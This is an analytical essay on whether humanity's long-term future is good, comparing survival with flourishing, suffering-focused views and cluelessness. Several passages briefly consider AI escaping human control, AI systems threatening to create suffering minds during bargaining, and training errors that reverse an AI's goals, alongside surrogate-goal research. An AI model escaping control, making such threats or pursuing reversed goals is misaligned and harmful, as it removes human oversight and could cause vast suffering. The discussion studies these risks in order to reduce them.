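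The harm from one mistake depends on how the parts of a good future combine. A society that scores 80% on each of ten factors gets 80% overall if the factors are averaged, but about 11% if they are multiplied. Moorhouse and MacAskill think multiplication is often closer to the truth. A world of happy, free clones could fall far short for lack of variety, and a life that goes well except for severe depression may be closer to an average life than to the best ones. Their toy model multiplies five independent factors, each a random value between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand is worth 0.48 or more.

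The low result depends as much on the five factors being independent as on multiplying them. If they always rose and fell together, each would still average 0.5, but the average future would be worth about 0.17, more than five times as much as when they are independent. A society that is good at working out what matters might well get many of these questions right. Multiplication therefore makes a low F plausible, but we can't use the toy model to estimate how low it is.

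Even if very few possible futures are very good, people could still reach one by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because people designed them. This comparison doesn't settle whether future people will agree on good values and pursue them.

### Which moral views are hard to please

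The second argument in *No Easy Eutopia* is based on moral theories rather than possible mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory "fussy" if, by its standards, mostly-great futures are very unlikely unless people deliberately aim for what is best, and "easygoing" if many ordinary good futures would count as mostly great.

Some theories put no upper limit on value. Under total utilitarianism, for example, twice as many equally happy people are twice as good, so value grows roughly in proportion to resources. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If nobody else would put the rest to good use, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible. To come close to the best possible future, our descendants would also have to use most of those resources in nearly the best way, and a few uses may be far better than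 all the others. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what very different minds could feel, but even uncertainty about how good the best uses are raises their expected value relative to the rest.

Other theories set a ceiling on value, but whether this makes common-sense utopia nearly as good as possible depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably tiny compared with everything else out there. Over such a small range, a curve that flattens towards a ceiling is almost straight, so in practice value still grows in proportion to the resources we use, and the theory is as fussy as total utilitarianism.

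If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, and is low enough that we could get close to it, the result depends on how the theory combines good and bad.

- The theory might apply the limits to good and bad separately and then add the results. Suppose one star system of happy lives gets more than halfway to the upper limit, and one star system of miserable lives gets more than halfway to an equally distant lower limit. A civilisation across all 10^22 stars in reach, with misery around just one of them, then scores below 0.5 however good the rest is.
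- The theory might subtract the bad from the good first and then apply the limit. This gives an easygoing view, but with an odd consequence. Imagine millions of galaxies in which good and bad exactly cancel out, a future no better than extinction. Adding one happy star system would turn it into a mostly-great future.

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off, so that one more happy star system would barely change the total. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the problem and noted that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. MacAskill added that the approach only works if it counts just the difference humanity makes, and that it would probably make early extinction look very good in expectation. This is because the value of good futures is capped while bad ones can get worse without limit,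 so a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a great one.

This is a good argument against most simple theories that someone might use to defend an easy eutopia, but it is weaker against someone who has no such theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that can rank any two prospects and obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and they call the first requirement a very substantive assumption. Their argument doesn't apply to someone who thinks that common-sense utopia and a galaxy of blissful machines can't be compared.

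Most people are also unsure which theory is right, so the result depends on how they combine theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and the rest split between eutopia and extinction, with an ambitious one, with a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They give equal credence to three theories: one with no limits on value, one with limits at both ends and one with only an upper limit. If they assume that all three agree on how much better the best future is than extinction, the safe option is much better and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. If they instead put the theories on a common scale pair by pair, based on what each pair seems to agree about, the ambitious option is much better. They think the more plausible methods give extra weight to theories without limits, but they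 don't insist on this. A reader could accept their reasoning about each theory, combine the theories differently and still prefer to aim for common-sense utopia.

### The world that needed saving

Even someone who puts survival first should ask what kind of world survival work tends to save. In *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell (2018) pointed out that the value of the future in general may differ from its value in the cases where we prevented a disaster. Suppose we don't know whether people can become permanently peaceful or will always return to war and mass torture, and that the peaceful future would be very good and the violent one very bad. Nuclear war is more likely to end the violent world than the peaceful one, so it would tend to prevent the worse future. Asteroids are equally likely to hit either world, so stopping them saves an average world, while preventing nuclear war mostly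 saves violent ones. One reader replied that much of the risk of nuclear war comes from accidents, which are weak evidence of how violent people are. Trammell accepted that this narrows the gap between the two cases.

In an example from Forethought's supplement, every future is positive. The world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, flourishing is 10% and the risk is 20%. Suppose we learn that our work prevented a catastrophe. The chance that we live in the badly run world rises to 38/40, or 95%, and expected flourishing falls to 1.9%, so survival work is worth about a fifth of what it seemed.

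The size of this discount depends on how much the work reduces risk in each world. The example assumes a project that removes the same share of the risk in both worlds, such as a tenth, and so prevents 19 times as many catastrophes in the badly run world. If a project instead removes one percentage point of risk in each world, it is equally likely to have prevented a catastrophe in either, and expected flourishing stays at 10%. Work that succeeds only where institutions function would mostly save the better world. Trammell made a similar point about efforts to widen moral concern, which would reduce risk only if they also made people better.

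Commenters on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* doubted that more dangerous worlds are also worse ones. One argued that competition between companies and countries increases the risk from AI but has also driven much of human progress, so a world with a single power might be safer but worse. Another said their estimate of the risk depends on technical matters, such as how hard alignment is, that have little to do with how good people's values are. MacAskill replied that in a well-run world somebody else would probably have reduced the risk anyway, so a world in which your effort was decisive is probably badly run. He also doubted that we can infer much about a world with advanced AI from the past benefits of competition.

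MacAskill and Trammell describe a case in which a world saved from AI takeover might have better prospects than average. If the same hardware can in principle do much more than anyone now knows, AI could become dangerous faster, but each computer could also support more value. They think the opposite, pessimistic effect is stronger but admit that this is debatable. For AI, where much of the danger may come from technical difficulty rather than bad values, a fivefold discount looks too large.

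### From a large problem to a good project

The ratio of 36 compares complete solutions to the two problems, but no donor or researcher can solve either one completely. They need to know how much good their next dollar or hour would do. The supplement estimates that flourishing is the larger problem by a factor of about 100. To compare the value of extra effort, it adds two more guesses, that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, meaning that the same proportional increase in effort solves a smaller share of it.

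Improving the future beyond survival is arguably more neglected than survival itself, because most people badly want to stay alive. If Americans value their lives at $10 million each, they would be willing to pay more than a trillion dollars to remove a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. As the danger becomes clearer, people should put some of that money and attention into preventing it, even without help from altruists. Few people care nearly as much about whether distant galaxies are put to the best use. A commenter objected that competition may keep survival neglected, since an AI company that holds back may let a less careful rival go first. MacAskill found this plausible but only partly agreed.

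Forethought writes that if the case for work on flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability. There is little public demand for the work, which makes it hard as well as neglected. One country can stockpile protective equipment and one company can fund alignment research, but rules about the rights of digital minds or ownership of other star systems need wide agreement. Some of these problems will arise only after AI has become very powerful, when early work may be out of date and AI systems can do much of the thinking. New fields take years to grow, so the work looks more promising if human-level AI is at least three years away.

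MacAskill and Trammell are optimistic for two main reasons. Work on AI takeover also looked hopeless at first, and they were very sceptical of it, until years of research and new organisations gave people useful things to do. They also think researchers can start on small versions of the later problems, such as which values to give today's AI systems and who may mine asteroids.

They conclude that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out. Taken literally, this would make flourishing about 100 times as high a priority as survival, or anywhere from 10 to 1,000 times using the ends of their ranges. But they claim only that flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark" as survival, and recommend a mixture of both. The forum essay *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* goes further and says that an extra unit of effort does more good when it goes to flourishing. The cautious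 conclusion is better. MacAskill and Trammell argue that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of about 100, but that rule covers only how quickly effort produces progress, and effort to improve the future might instead make it worse. If a policy has a 51% chance of improving the future by one unit and a 49% chance of worsening it by one, its expected benefit is only 0.02 units, even though it is certain to change the future by a full unit.

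One commenter argued that promoting flourishing is more robust than promoting survival, since survival may turn out to be bad. MacAskill agreed and said this was part of the motivation for the series. Another commenter replied that the robustness disappears in practice. Giving digital minds rights might protect them from terrible treatment, or it might quickly leave humans outnumbered and powerless. Helping humanity survive is at least a clearer goal. This objection is a real difficulty for several of the proposals.

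Carl Shulman raised a different problem in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*. If value is the product of many factors and society gets most of them wrong, fixing one still leaves a disaster. With ten factors at 50% each, the future is worth about 0.1% of the maximum, and perfecting one factor doubles that to only about 0.2%. Shulman thinks the worlds that matter most are those where better knowledge and bargaining would lead society to get things right anyway, and that the best thing to do in them is to prevent a disruption, such as a permanent dictatorship by a human or an AI.

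MacAskill replied that the severity of the problem depends on the number of factors. It is much milder with five than with a hundred, and we might improve several at once or live in a world where only one is still wrong. But he largely agrees that we should act as if careful thinkers, human or not, would come to share the right values, because our efforts would achieve more in that case.

Accepting this weakens the argument from scale. Suppose there is a 10% chance that society is on course for 90% of the value of the best feasible future and a 90% chance that it is on course for 1%. The average is about 10%, so the ratio is still about 36. But about 90% of the expected value is in the first case, where S is 80% and F is 90%. In that case, fully solving survival gains 18 points and fully solving flourishing gains only 8. MacAskill could answer that F may be low even where people would agree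 after enough reflection, since they might never get the chance to reflect or to act on their conclusions. He keeps F at 10% in his own example of a world with broad agreement. He and Shulman therefore disagree partly about how much protection good values need before they can do any good.

Some AI safety researchers go further than Shulman and expect alignment to bring most of the value by itself. The most extreme version of this view is that we will probably get a nearly ideal future if we solve alignment and will all die if we don't. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that an exclusive focus on survival would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless. It considers three reasons for expecting this and finds none adequate: that surviving societies will converge on something near the best, that value has an upper limit, and that the best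 uses of resources are vastly better than the rest.

The claim about alignment depends on the first of these reasons, because aligned AI systems would deliver a near-best future only if their makers, or whoever the makers answer to, came to want one. The critics may be right that most people would favour a flourishing world if they had long enough to think, but people could want everyone to flourish and still choose common-sense utopia. Whether common-sense utopia counts as most of the value depends on the argument about fussy moral views. Solving alignment may well be nearly enough for somebody who is content with common-sense utopia, but most of the work would remain for somebody who thinks total utilitarianism is roughly right.

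### Aiming for a place to steer from

If nobody knows which future is best, MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents this as a halfway stage, a society that is well placed to reach a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like.

The idea differs from utopianism, which picks a final destination and has produced many ideal societies that later generations found horrifying. It also differs from what the futurist Kevin Kelly called protopianism, which fixes the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks protopianism isn't enough when advanced AI brings many huge problems at once and society has to choose between them. For example, it gives no guidance on whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

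MacAskill borrows from the philosopher John Rawls to describe what a viatopia would contain. Rawls described goods, such as health and freedom of thought, that people want whatever their other aims. The equivalent goods for a society might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and organise public debate so that better arguments tend to win. One version is the "long reflection", an earlier proposal by MacAskill and Toby Ord, in which humanity would first make itself safe and then spend a long time working out what a good life is before doing anything irreversible.

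Viatopia makes the case for flourishing more practical, but it blurs the line between flourishing and survival, because a very low risk of catastrophe is part of viatopia. It is also in tension with itself, since MacAskill wants society to keep its options open but wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which would partly lock them in. If value is a product of factors, it also helps when the factors succeed or fail together, and a single decision-maker would make that more likely. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill admits that this favours autocracy outside our solar system, where a real chance of a near-best outcome might be better than a guarantee of an acceptable one. He says he is "really torn" and has a strong prior in favour of liberal and decentralised societies.

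A questioner in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why anyone should aim at a narrow target that, according to the series, we should expect to miss. The questioner compared society to a ship moving through better and worse waters, and wanted to improve the ship so that it reliably reaches better waters, even if it never finds the best. Much of the work toward viatopia would improve the ship in this way. The two approaches differ once society reaches a good and safe state. The questioner would be glad with a very good state that is easy to reach and hard to lose. Someone who takes *No Easy Eutopia* seriously would worry that a comfortable society at 20% of its potential might stay there permanently.

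People also disagree about which futures a viatopia should keep open. Moorhouse contrasts those who want the future to stay recognisably human in its values with those who think a great future must be radically different, perhaps with other beings in charge. Both groups want to avoid an AI catastrophe, so they can work together for now. Once that danger has passed, the second group might see a decision to let AI successors take over as moral progress, while the first might see it as the loss of almost everything.

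## The view that preventing suffering comes first

Carla put the value of the future given survival at −10. She might expect more happiness than suffering but think suffering matters much more, or she might weigh the two equally and expect more suffering.

Most people who put suffering first give it extra moral weight. They include Brian Tomasik, whose essays began much of the work on s-risks; David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016); and Magnus Vinding and Tobias Baumann, who founded the Center for Reducing Suffering. But Anthis counts happiness and suffering equally, and disagrees with the optimists about what will happen.

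Neither group has to think that the whole future will be hellish, because even a mostly happy future can contain an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, but that is still more than a million billion unhappy beings for every person alive today.

### Extra weight or a worse forecast

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets. Each ticket is a possible future, and some of the prizes are terrible. More tickets are worth having only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is greater than the weight the buyer gives to suffering relative to happiness. They would rather improve the tickets humanity already holds.

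They are fairly optimistic about the facts, and think expected happiness exceeds expected suffering, plausibly by quite a bit, when the two are weighted equally. But they reject the million-to-one ratio that some prominent effective altruists gave them in conversation, because nobody knows enough about the far future to be that confident. They also think the typical future is less likely to be good than the average suggests, since most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with vast amounts of it.

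Aslaug (2025), in *Jens Aslaug's Quick takes*, gives an extreme example of that gap. Aslaug values today's world at −1 because of wild animals, and gives the future a 90% chance of staying there, a 5% chance of reaching 10^1000 and a 5% chance of falling to −10^100. On these numbers, the future is probably bad, but its average value is enormously positive. The average depends entirely on the two exponents, and swapping them would make it enormously negative.

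In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates about a 70% chance that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it relieves. The estimate doesn't count happiness, which Tomasik says settlement would plausibly increase too, so an optimist could accept the estimate and still be glad that humanity survived.

The reasoning is that most ways of relieving suffering in space have a counterpart that adds to it. For instance, our descendants might rescue wild animals on other planets, but they might also spread wild animals to planets that have none. Tomasik thinks total suffering would probably rise even if every planet in reach already had suffering animals, because life on a planet uses so little of its star's energy. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. If computers used all of that light, total suffering would be about two thousand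 times Earth's even if each unit of energy produced only a millionth as much suffering as it does on Earth.

In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, published by Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares settling space to Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. He thinks the comparison makes settlement look better than it would be. Readers who would walk away from Omelas can share his view without a pessimistic forecast, but anyone who thinks enough happiness can make up for the child's misery will want to know how many such children there would be.

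### How suffering could reach that scale

Much suffering could arise without anyone wanting it. Almost any large goal gives a powerful agent, human or AI, a reason to gather resources, and most resources are in space. The agent would need workers, planners and researchers, and some of the software doing these jobs might be able to feel. Tomasik worries about learning algorithms that resemble the pain systems in animal brains. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, adds a concern about detailed simulations, which a civilisation might run to predict how aliens would evolve and behave. A more faithful simulation gives better predictions but is more likely to contain beings that can suffer, and removing their suffering could make the predictions less accurate.

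DiGiovanni thinks this danger is small if it is very easy to build minds that do the same work without suffering. If it is hard, the outcome depends on whether anyone cares enough to build them anyway. Most slaveholders and most factory farmers have given little thought to their victims. People killed at least 10 billion land animals for food in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020.

Indifference does the most harm to beings that cannot protect themselves. People who can trade, vote or leave have some protection even from those who don't care about them. A digital worker whose owner controls its hardware has nothing to bargain with. Anthis also describes a more hopeful possibility. If the capacity to feel turns out to be of little use in a worker, builders might leave it out, and most of the beings that could still suffer would then have some power of their own.

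Conflict can produce suffering that no side wants. Suppose one AI system cares about other beings and its rival does not. The rival can threaten to create suffering minds unless it gets its way, and this works only because its target is compassionate. Once the threat has failed, carrying it out gains the rival nothing, so rational agents should usually reach a deal first. Rational governments should usually avoid war for the same reason, but they sometimes fight anyway. Each side may misjudge how far the other will go, or they may disagree about what split is fair and refuse to give way. DiGiovanni expects the same causes to apply to conflicts between advanced AI systems. Anthis notes that agents could protect themselves by committing in advance to ignore threats, and that a threat can work without anyone carrying it out.

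Cruelty is rarer than indifference, but cruel people may be unusually likely to gain power. DiGiovanni cites research finding that sadism tends to accompany psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation. A cruel dictator with advanced AI might be able to keep a regime in place indefinitely. Many ordinary people also want some suffering for its own sake, because they feel that wrongdoers deserve more of it than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. This feeling has been common throughout history, so it may well last.

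AI training might also produce malice by accident. Most goals an AI could end up with have nothing to do with suffering, but if its makers trained it to care about suffering, a small error could reverse its aim. A low-stakes reversal happened at OpenAI in 2019, when a bug made a language model maximise outputs that people rated poorly instead of avoiding them. People who work on s-risks call such an error a near miss because the makers almost succeeded.

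Of the three possible causes of future suffering on a vast scale, indifference has the most support, because it has already led to factory farming and slavery. The argument that conflict could cause such suffering is based on a well-developed theory of war, but it also depends on the assumptions that software can suffer and that agents would create suffering software as a weapon. Deliberate cruelty on a cosmic scale requires somebody who is both cruel and securely in control of advanced technology.

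### Many small chances

Althaus and Gloor argue that people underestimate s-risks because they judge each scenario separately. If ten independent scenarios each had a 2% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18%. But the scenarios are not independent, because most of them require both digital minds that can suffer and a civilisation that spreads through space. If either is impossible, nearly all of the scenarios are ruled out. Listing many scenarios shows that s-risks could take many forms, but does little to establish how likely s-risks are.

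Althaus and Gloor accept that software that could suffer by accident could also be happy by accident, but argue that most people's idea of a good life is complicated, so a random process is more likely to produce something we would hate than something we would love. They also point out that the balance is bad for anyone who gives suffering even somewhat more weight than happiness. DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and that there is no direct evidence for them.

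Preventing the worst futures can still be a priority even if they are unlikely. Suppose that 99 futures out of 100 contain one unit of suffering and the other contains 10,000. Removing all the suffering from the ordinary futures would lower the expected total by 0.99. Cutting the chance of the terrible one from 1% to 0.9% would lower it by about 10. DiGiovanni adds that people who avoid the terrible futures will probably want to deal with familiar kinds of suffering, such as disease and poverty, and will have the technology to do so. The argument is sound if the worst futures are that bad, but it depends on the figure of 10,000, which nobody has a way to check.

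### Happiness made on purpose

Optimists reply, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz did, that happiness created deliberately should outweigh harm caused incidentally. Suppose that minds designed to be happy yield 1,000 units of happiness for each unit of resources, and that each unit of resources used for anything else causes one unit of suffering. If a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness, our descendants would need to spend only about 0.1% of their resources on happy minds for the total to be positive. If suffering counts 100 times as much, they would need to spend about 9%.

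This is a strong reply to someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, provided that anyone wants to spend the 0.1%. Aslaug doubted that, because many people care about conserving nature and hardly anyone seems interested in mass-producing happiness. A commenter answered that moral ideas take time to spread. In the United States, 65 years passed between the founding of one of the earliest gay rights groups and the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, and effective altruists have been concerned about wild animal suffering for only 10 to 20 years. Aslaug agreed that 90% was too high for a future like the present, but still feared that AI might lock in today's values.

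Anthis gives two more reasons to be wary of relying on good intentions. Large organisations such as companies and governments develop their own incentives, so they often fail to do what the people in them want. And when a powerful technology pursues a goal very efficiently, a small mistake in the goal can make the result badly wrong.

Althaus and Gloor accept part of the optimists' argument. They agree that people who cared about both creating happiness and preventing suffering could probably do more of the first, and that this is a valid concern even for someone who gives suffering somewhat more weight. But they think the practical situation still favours preventing suffering, because a wonderful future requires many things to go right, whereas avoiding the worst futures may require much less and very few people are working on it. One can agree that s-risks deserve more effort without believing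 that humanity's survival would be bad in expectation.

### Anthis's scorecard

Anthis tried to weigh all the considerations together in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*. The essay gives the best support for and objections to each of 23 arguments. A positive score for an argument means that it is evidence that human expansion into space would be good. Six arguments favour optimism and six favour pessimism.

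| For a good future | For a bad future |
|---|---|
| Violence, poverty and disease have declined | Humans have a long record of harming each other and animals |
| People want good more than bad, and technology helps them get what they want | People also want power, status and novelty, which often harm others |
| Evolution can favour altruists | Evolution tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
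| Beings that can suffer may be able to protect themselves | Beings that can suffer may be powerless |
| Cooperation pays | Threats can pay too |
| Future people may discover moral truths and act on them | Even very rich people can be unhappy |

The other eleven could count for either side. They include whether suffering is easier to produce than happiness, what digital minds would be like, what would happen to the universe without us, and where zero lies on the scale of value. The last matters because a universe full of minds that are mildly content and slightly bored could be a little better or a little worse than nothing, and with enough such minds the total difference would be huge.

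Anthis adds the scores and gets −7. Anthis also tries treating each score as a power of two, assuming that each extra point doubles an argument's strength. A score of 10 then counts as 1,024 and a score of 5 as 32, so one argument with a 10 outweighs 31 arguments with a 5. This method gives an average of −410. The two results are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared.

Anthis's split of 30% highly negative, 40% weakly negative and 30% weakly positive shows the results of various methods of combining scores, applied to Anthis's scores or to other people's. It doesn't mean that there is a 30% chance of a terrible future, or that Anthis thinks there is. Someone who tried a different set of methods would get different percentages without learning anything new about the future.

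Anthis's list of arguments is more useful than the total score, because the arguments overlap and Anthis doesn't explain each score. For example, factory farming and wild animal suffering appear as evidence about good intentions, because arguably nobody intended them, and again as evidence about bad intentions, because people could act against them and choose not to. Anthis tries to divide such evidence between the arguments it supports, but leaves a proper method for doing so to future work.

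Anthis cautiously concludes that the expected value of human expansion is "not highly positive". That is enough to argue against prioritizing work on extinction risk, which Anthis thinks should come before other promising work only if the future is very good in expectation. Anthis would like 5 to 30 people to read the arguments and give their own estimates as ranges, but expects to learn more from research on cooperation, digital minds and concrete scenarios than from further debate of this kind. In eight years of holding this view, Anthis had found very little new evidence through armchair reasoning.

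### Why they do not welcome extinction

Nearly all of the writers discussed here reject the conclusion that, if the future looks bad, suffering reducers should hope for extinction or even try to bring it about. Their reasons are mostly practical.

Tomasik gives the most detailed argument for cooperation. Most people want humanity to survive, and those who keep developing AI and space technology will end up with most of the power. A small group that fought them would almost certainly lose. It would do better to accept the settlement of space in return for safeguards against suffering. If opposition had a one in a thousand chance of preventing all future suffering, and a compromise had a one in ten chance of preventing a fifth of it, the compromise would prevent twenty times as much in expectation.

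Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful strategies never betrayed first. If one group funds lobbying against space exploration and another funds lobbying for it, much of the money cancels out, and both could spend it on something they agree about. Hostility would also damage the cause. Almost everyone wants less suffering, but Tomasik fears that this could change if people came to associate the idea with a group they despised. He resisted this argument when Carl Shulman first made it to him, but later accepted it.

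The weak point in the argument for cooperation is that suffering reducers may have little to offer. A group too small to stop the settlement of space gives up little by promising not to try. But the group may not need much bargaining power, because many safeguards against suffering may require little sacrifice from the other side, and most people would welcome them for their own sake. The argument explains why Carla should not work for extinction, but she could fully accept it and still think that an empty universe would be better.

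Moral uncertainty also gives her a reason to doubt that. Althaus and Gloor mention a moral parliament, in which each ethical view gets votes according to how plausible a person finds it. Suffering reduction would get many votes, but views that value survival would get some too, so even a committed suffering reducer should welcome some efforts to keep humanity's options open. Tomasik thinks there may be a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would count some ordinary physical processes as suffering. In that case, much of the universe might already contain suffering that only an advanced civilisation could relieve. Moral uncertainty does not sway Anthis, who doubts that there is any moral truth to be uncertain about but still accepts the case for cooperating with people who have other values.

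Extinction might not keep space empty either, because aliens might settle it. In Tomasik's example, humans have a 50% chance of keeping control of space settlement, and would cause half as much suffering as aliens if they did. If settlement by aliens and settlement by an AI out of human control are each worth −1, settlement from Earth is worth −0.75 on average. Humanity's absence is then worse only if the chance that aliens would settle the region is above 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident. Forethought's guesses put the chance at about 75%, which would make the two outcomes about equally bad. The threshold would be higher if an AI out of human control caused more harm than aliens would, and lower if it caused less.

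The simplest reason is that making the future less cruel is better work. It helps in every world where humanity survives, and people with almost any values can support it. Althaus and Gloor think greater global stability plausibly improves both the odds of survival and the quality of the future that follows. They worry more about disaster shelters, which might help humanity recover with worse values and a fiercer arms race than it has now.

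### What they recommend for AI

People who put preventing suffering first have mixed feelings about AI alignment. An AI that escaped human control might run vast numbers of programs that suffer, or get into destructive conflicts with other AI systems. Tomasik points out that even a paperclip maximizer would need to do science, build robots and plan, so we can't assume it would leave a universe free of suffering. But DiGiovanni lists three ways alignment could make things worse. People might use an obedient AI to create many minds without looking after them, a cruel person might gain control of it, and near misses become more likely as training gets closer to success. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is probably not a robust way to reduce s-risks.

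DiGiovanni has more confidence in research on how to keep AI systems from fighting each other. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, which means training it to care about something harmless as much as its real aims. For example, it might mind the creation of a certain meaningless object as much as it minds harm to the people it serves. A rival would then have reason to threaten to make the object instead of threatening to hurt people, and nobody would suffer if the bargaining failed. For this to work, the AI must bargain over the object just as it would have bargained over the people. Other researchers look for ways for AI systems to prove their intentions to each other, or to agree on a split when they have different ideas of what is fair.

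AI companies can help by coordinating with each other. Companies that are racing may skip precautions against unlikely disasters, because such precautions don't make their products better at ordinary tasks. AIs that different companies train separately may also have incompatible standards for a fair bargain. DiGiovanni also recommends stronger security against hackers and better internal checks, so that no malicious person can take control of a powerful system.

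Some of the recommended work is political. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann warns that hostile factions with very different values are more likely to fight, and less likely to agree even on measures against suffering that would take few resources. He guesses that a world with all four of his risk factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one. The Center for Reducing Suffering is therefore interested in voting reform, public service broadcasting and citizens' assemblies, which might reduce polarisation.

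Anthis focuses more on whose interests an AI serves. An AI that did exactly what humans wanted would care about animals and digital minds only as much as humans do, and that might not be enough. Anthis therefore favours moral circle expansion, or persuading people to take the interests of more kinds of beings seriously. DiGiovanni worries that this could backfire. People who came to value digital minds might create far more of them, some with miserable lives. An AI that had learned to care about those minds could also do much more damage in a near miss.

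These priorities have become less unusual among longtermists. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports the impression that longtermists pay more attention to AI risks other than extinction than they did a few years ago. Hutchinson suggests that alignment may look more promising than it used to, and that the speed of AI progress and worries about American government may also have contributed, but thinks some of the shift may be social. Longtermists could have shifted for any of these reasons without becoming more pessimistic about the far future.

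Because so many of the proposals could do harm, much of the work on s-risks is research into which ones would help. DiGiovanni recommends building knowledge and a community of people who could act later, when they will know more but have less time. This plan assumes that researchers can already tell which preparations will be useful, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has expressed doubts about its own impact.

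## The view that nobody can tell whether the future is good

Anna, Bashir and Carla each put a different figure on the value given survival. Some writers think no figure is justified, because the considerations on both sides are vast and nobody has a principled way to weigh them. Philosophers call this cluelessness.

Some ignorance about the future doesn't matter for decisions. If you leave home a minute late, you delay other people and eventually change which children are born. Their descendants might include a tyrant or a peacemaker, but leaving late makes neither more likely than the other. MacAskill, quoted in *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026), treats such effects as cancelling out and bases his decisions on the effects he can estimate.

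Greaves calls the harder kind complex cluelessness, where we have specific reasons to expect a good future and specific reasons to expect a bad one, and the two sets aren't symmetrical. Future people may create happy minds on purpose, but they may also cause suffering on the scale of factory farming or far beyond it. These possibilities may not have exactly equal weight, so we can't assume they cancel out.

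### When ignorance gives an answer

The argument in *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus 2025) starts from how quickly forecasts lose accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that expert predictions about politics and economics were little better than chance five years ahead. Some demographers refuse to project populations more than about 30 years ahead. Yet the usual arguments for reducing extinction risk depend on lives being good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years.

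Kruus considers what follows if we know nothing at all about how good the distant future will be. For every possible utopia there is then an equally plausible dystopia, so the expected value of the future is zero. We can still assess extinction despite this ignorance, and it is bad only because of the people it would kill.

Kruus applies this to an older estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the century's existential risk from biology by 1%. That estimate counted 10^16 future years of life, but Kruus counts only 50 years for each of the 8 billion people alive now. The spending then costs more than $100 per year of life on five of six estimates, making it worse value than the best global health charities. These costs are too low, because Kruus divides by 0.99, the share of the risk that remains, instead of 0.01, the share that the spending removes. After correcting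 this, even the lowest cost is about $3,100 per year of life.

Kruus calculates that if 10^24 lives are at stake, moving from even odds to 50.00000001% confidence in a good future is enough to give it an astronomical expected value. An equally small shift in the other direction would make the expected value of survival astronomically negative. In the biology example, Kruus finds that 50.1% confidence is enough for the spending to beat the charities on most estimates. Correcting the same slip raises the required confidence to about 66%, if all the future years of life are either good or bad.

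Kruus's evidence of poor forecasting shows that we know little, but not that good and bad futures are equally likely. The argument from intentions and the history of powerless beings support opposite conclusions, so somebody still has to weigh them. With so many lives at stake, a difference in the tenth decimal place may change the answer for anyone who insists on a single probability.

### Where the weighing comes from

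In *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, Jim Buhler (2025) questions why we should trust anyone's weighing of the arguments. Two experts could know every argument about human survival and still disagree, because each has to rely on judgement calls, which are intuitions that no further argument supports. Buhler suggests that evolution may have shaped these intuitions, since people who felt optimistic about humanity's future may have had more children, whether or not they were right. In the companion post *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, Buhler adds that judging correctly what helps the far future never gave anyone an evolutionary advantage.

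A commenter replied that it is easy to make up such stories. Pessimism could have helped our ancestors notice danger, and nobody has shown that beliefs about the far future are heritable. Many people also feel that creating happy lives is morally neutral, which would be surprising if evolution had made us favour larger populations. The reply seems right, and Buhler calls the ideas preliminary. Even if the evolutionary story were true, it would only weaken optimism, not support pessimism.

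Buhler's question about judgement calls doesn't depend on the evolutionary story. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected that all belief involves judgement calls, even the belief that the external world exists, so a ban on them leads to scepticism about everything. Buhler answered that the question was whether these particular calls are reliable. People find out every day whether their beliefs about the world around them work, but they have had no such feedback on beliefs about the next million years.

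### A range instead of a number

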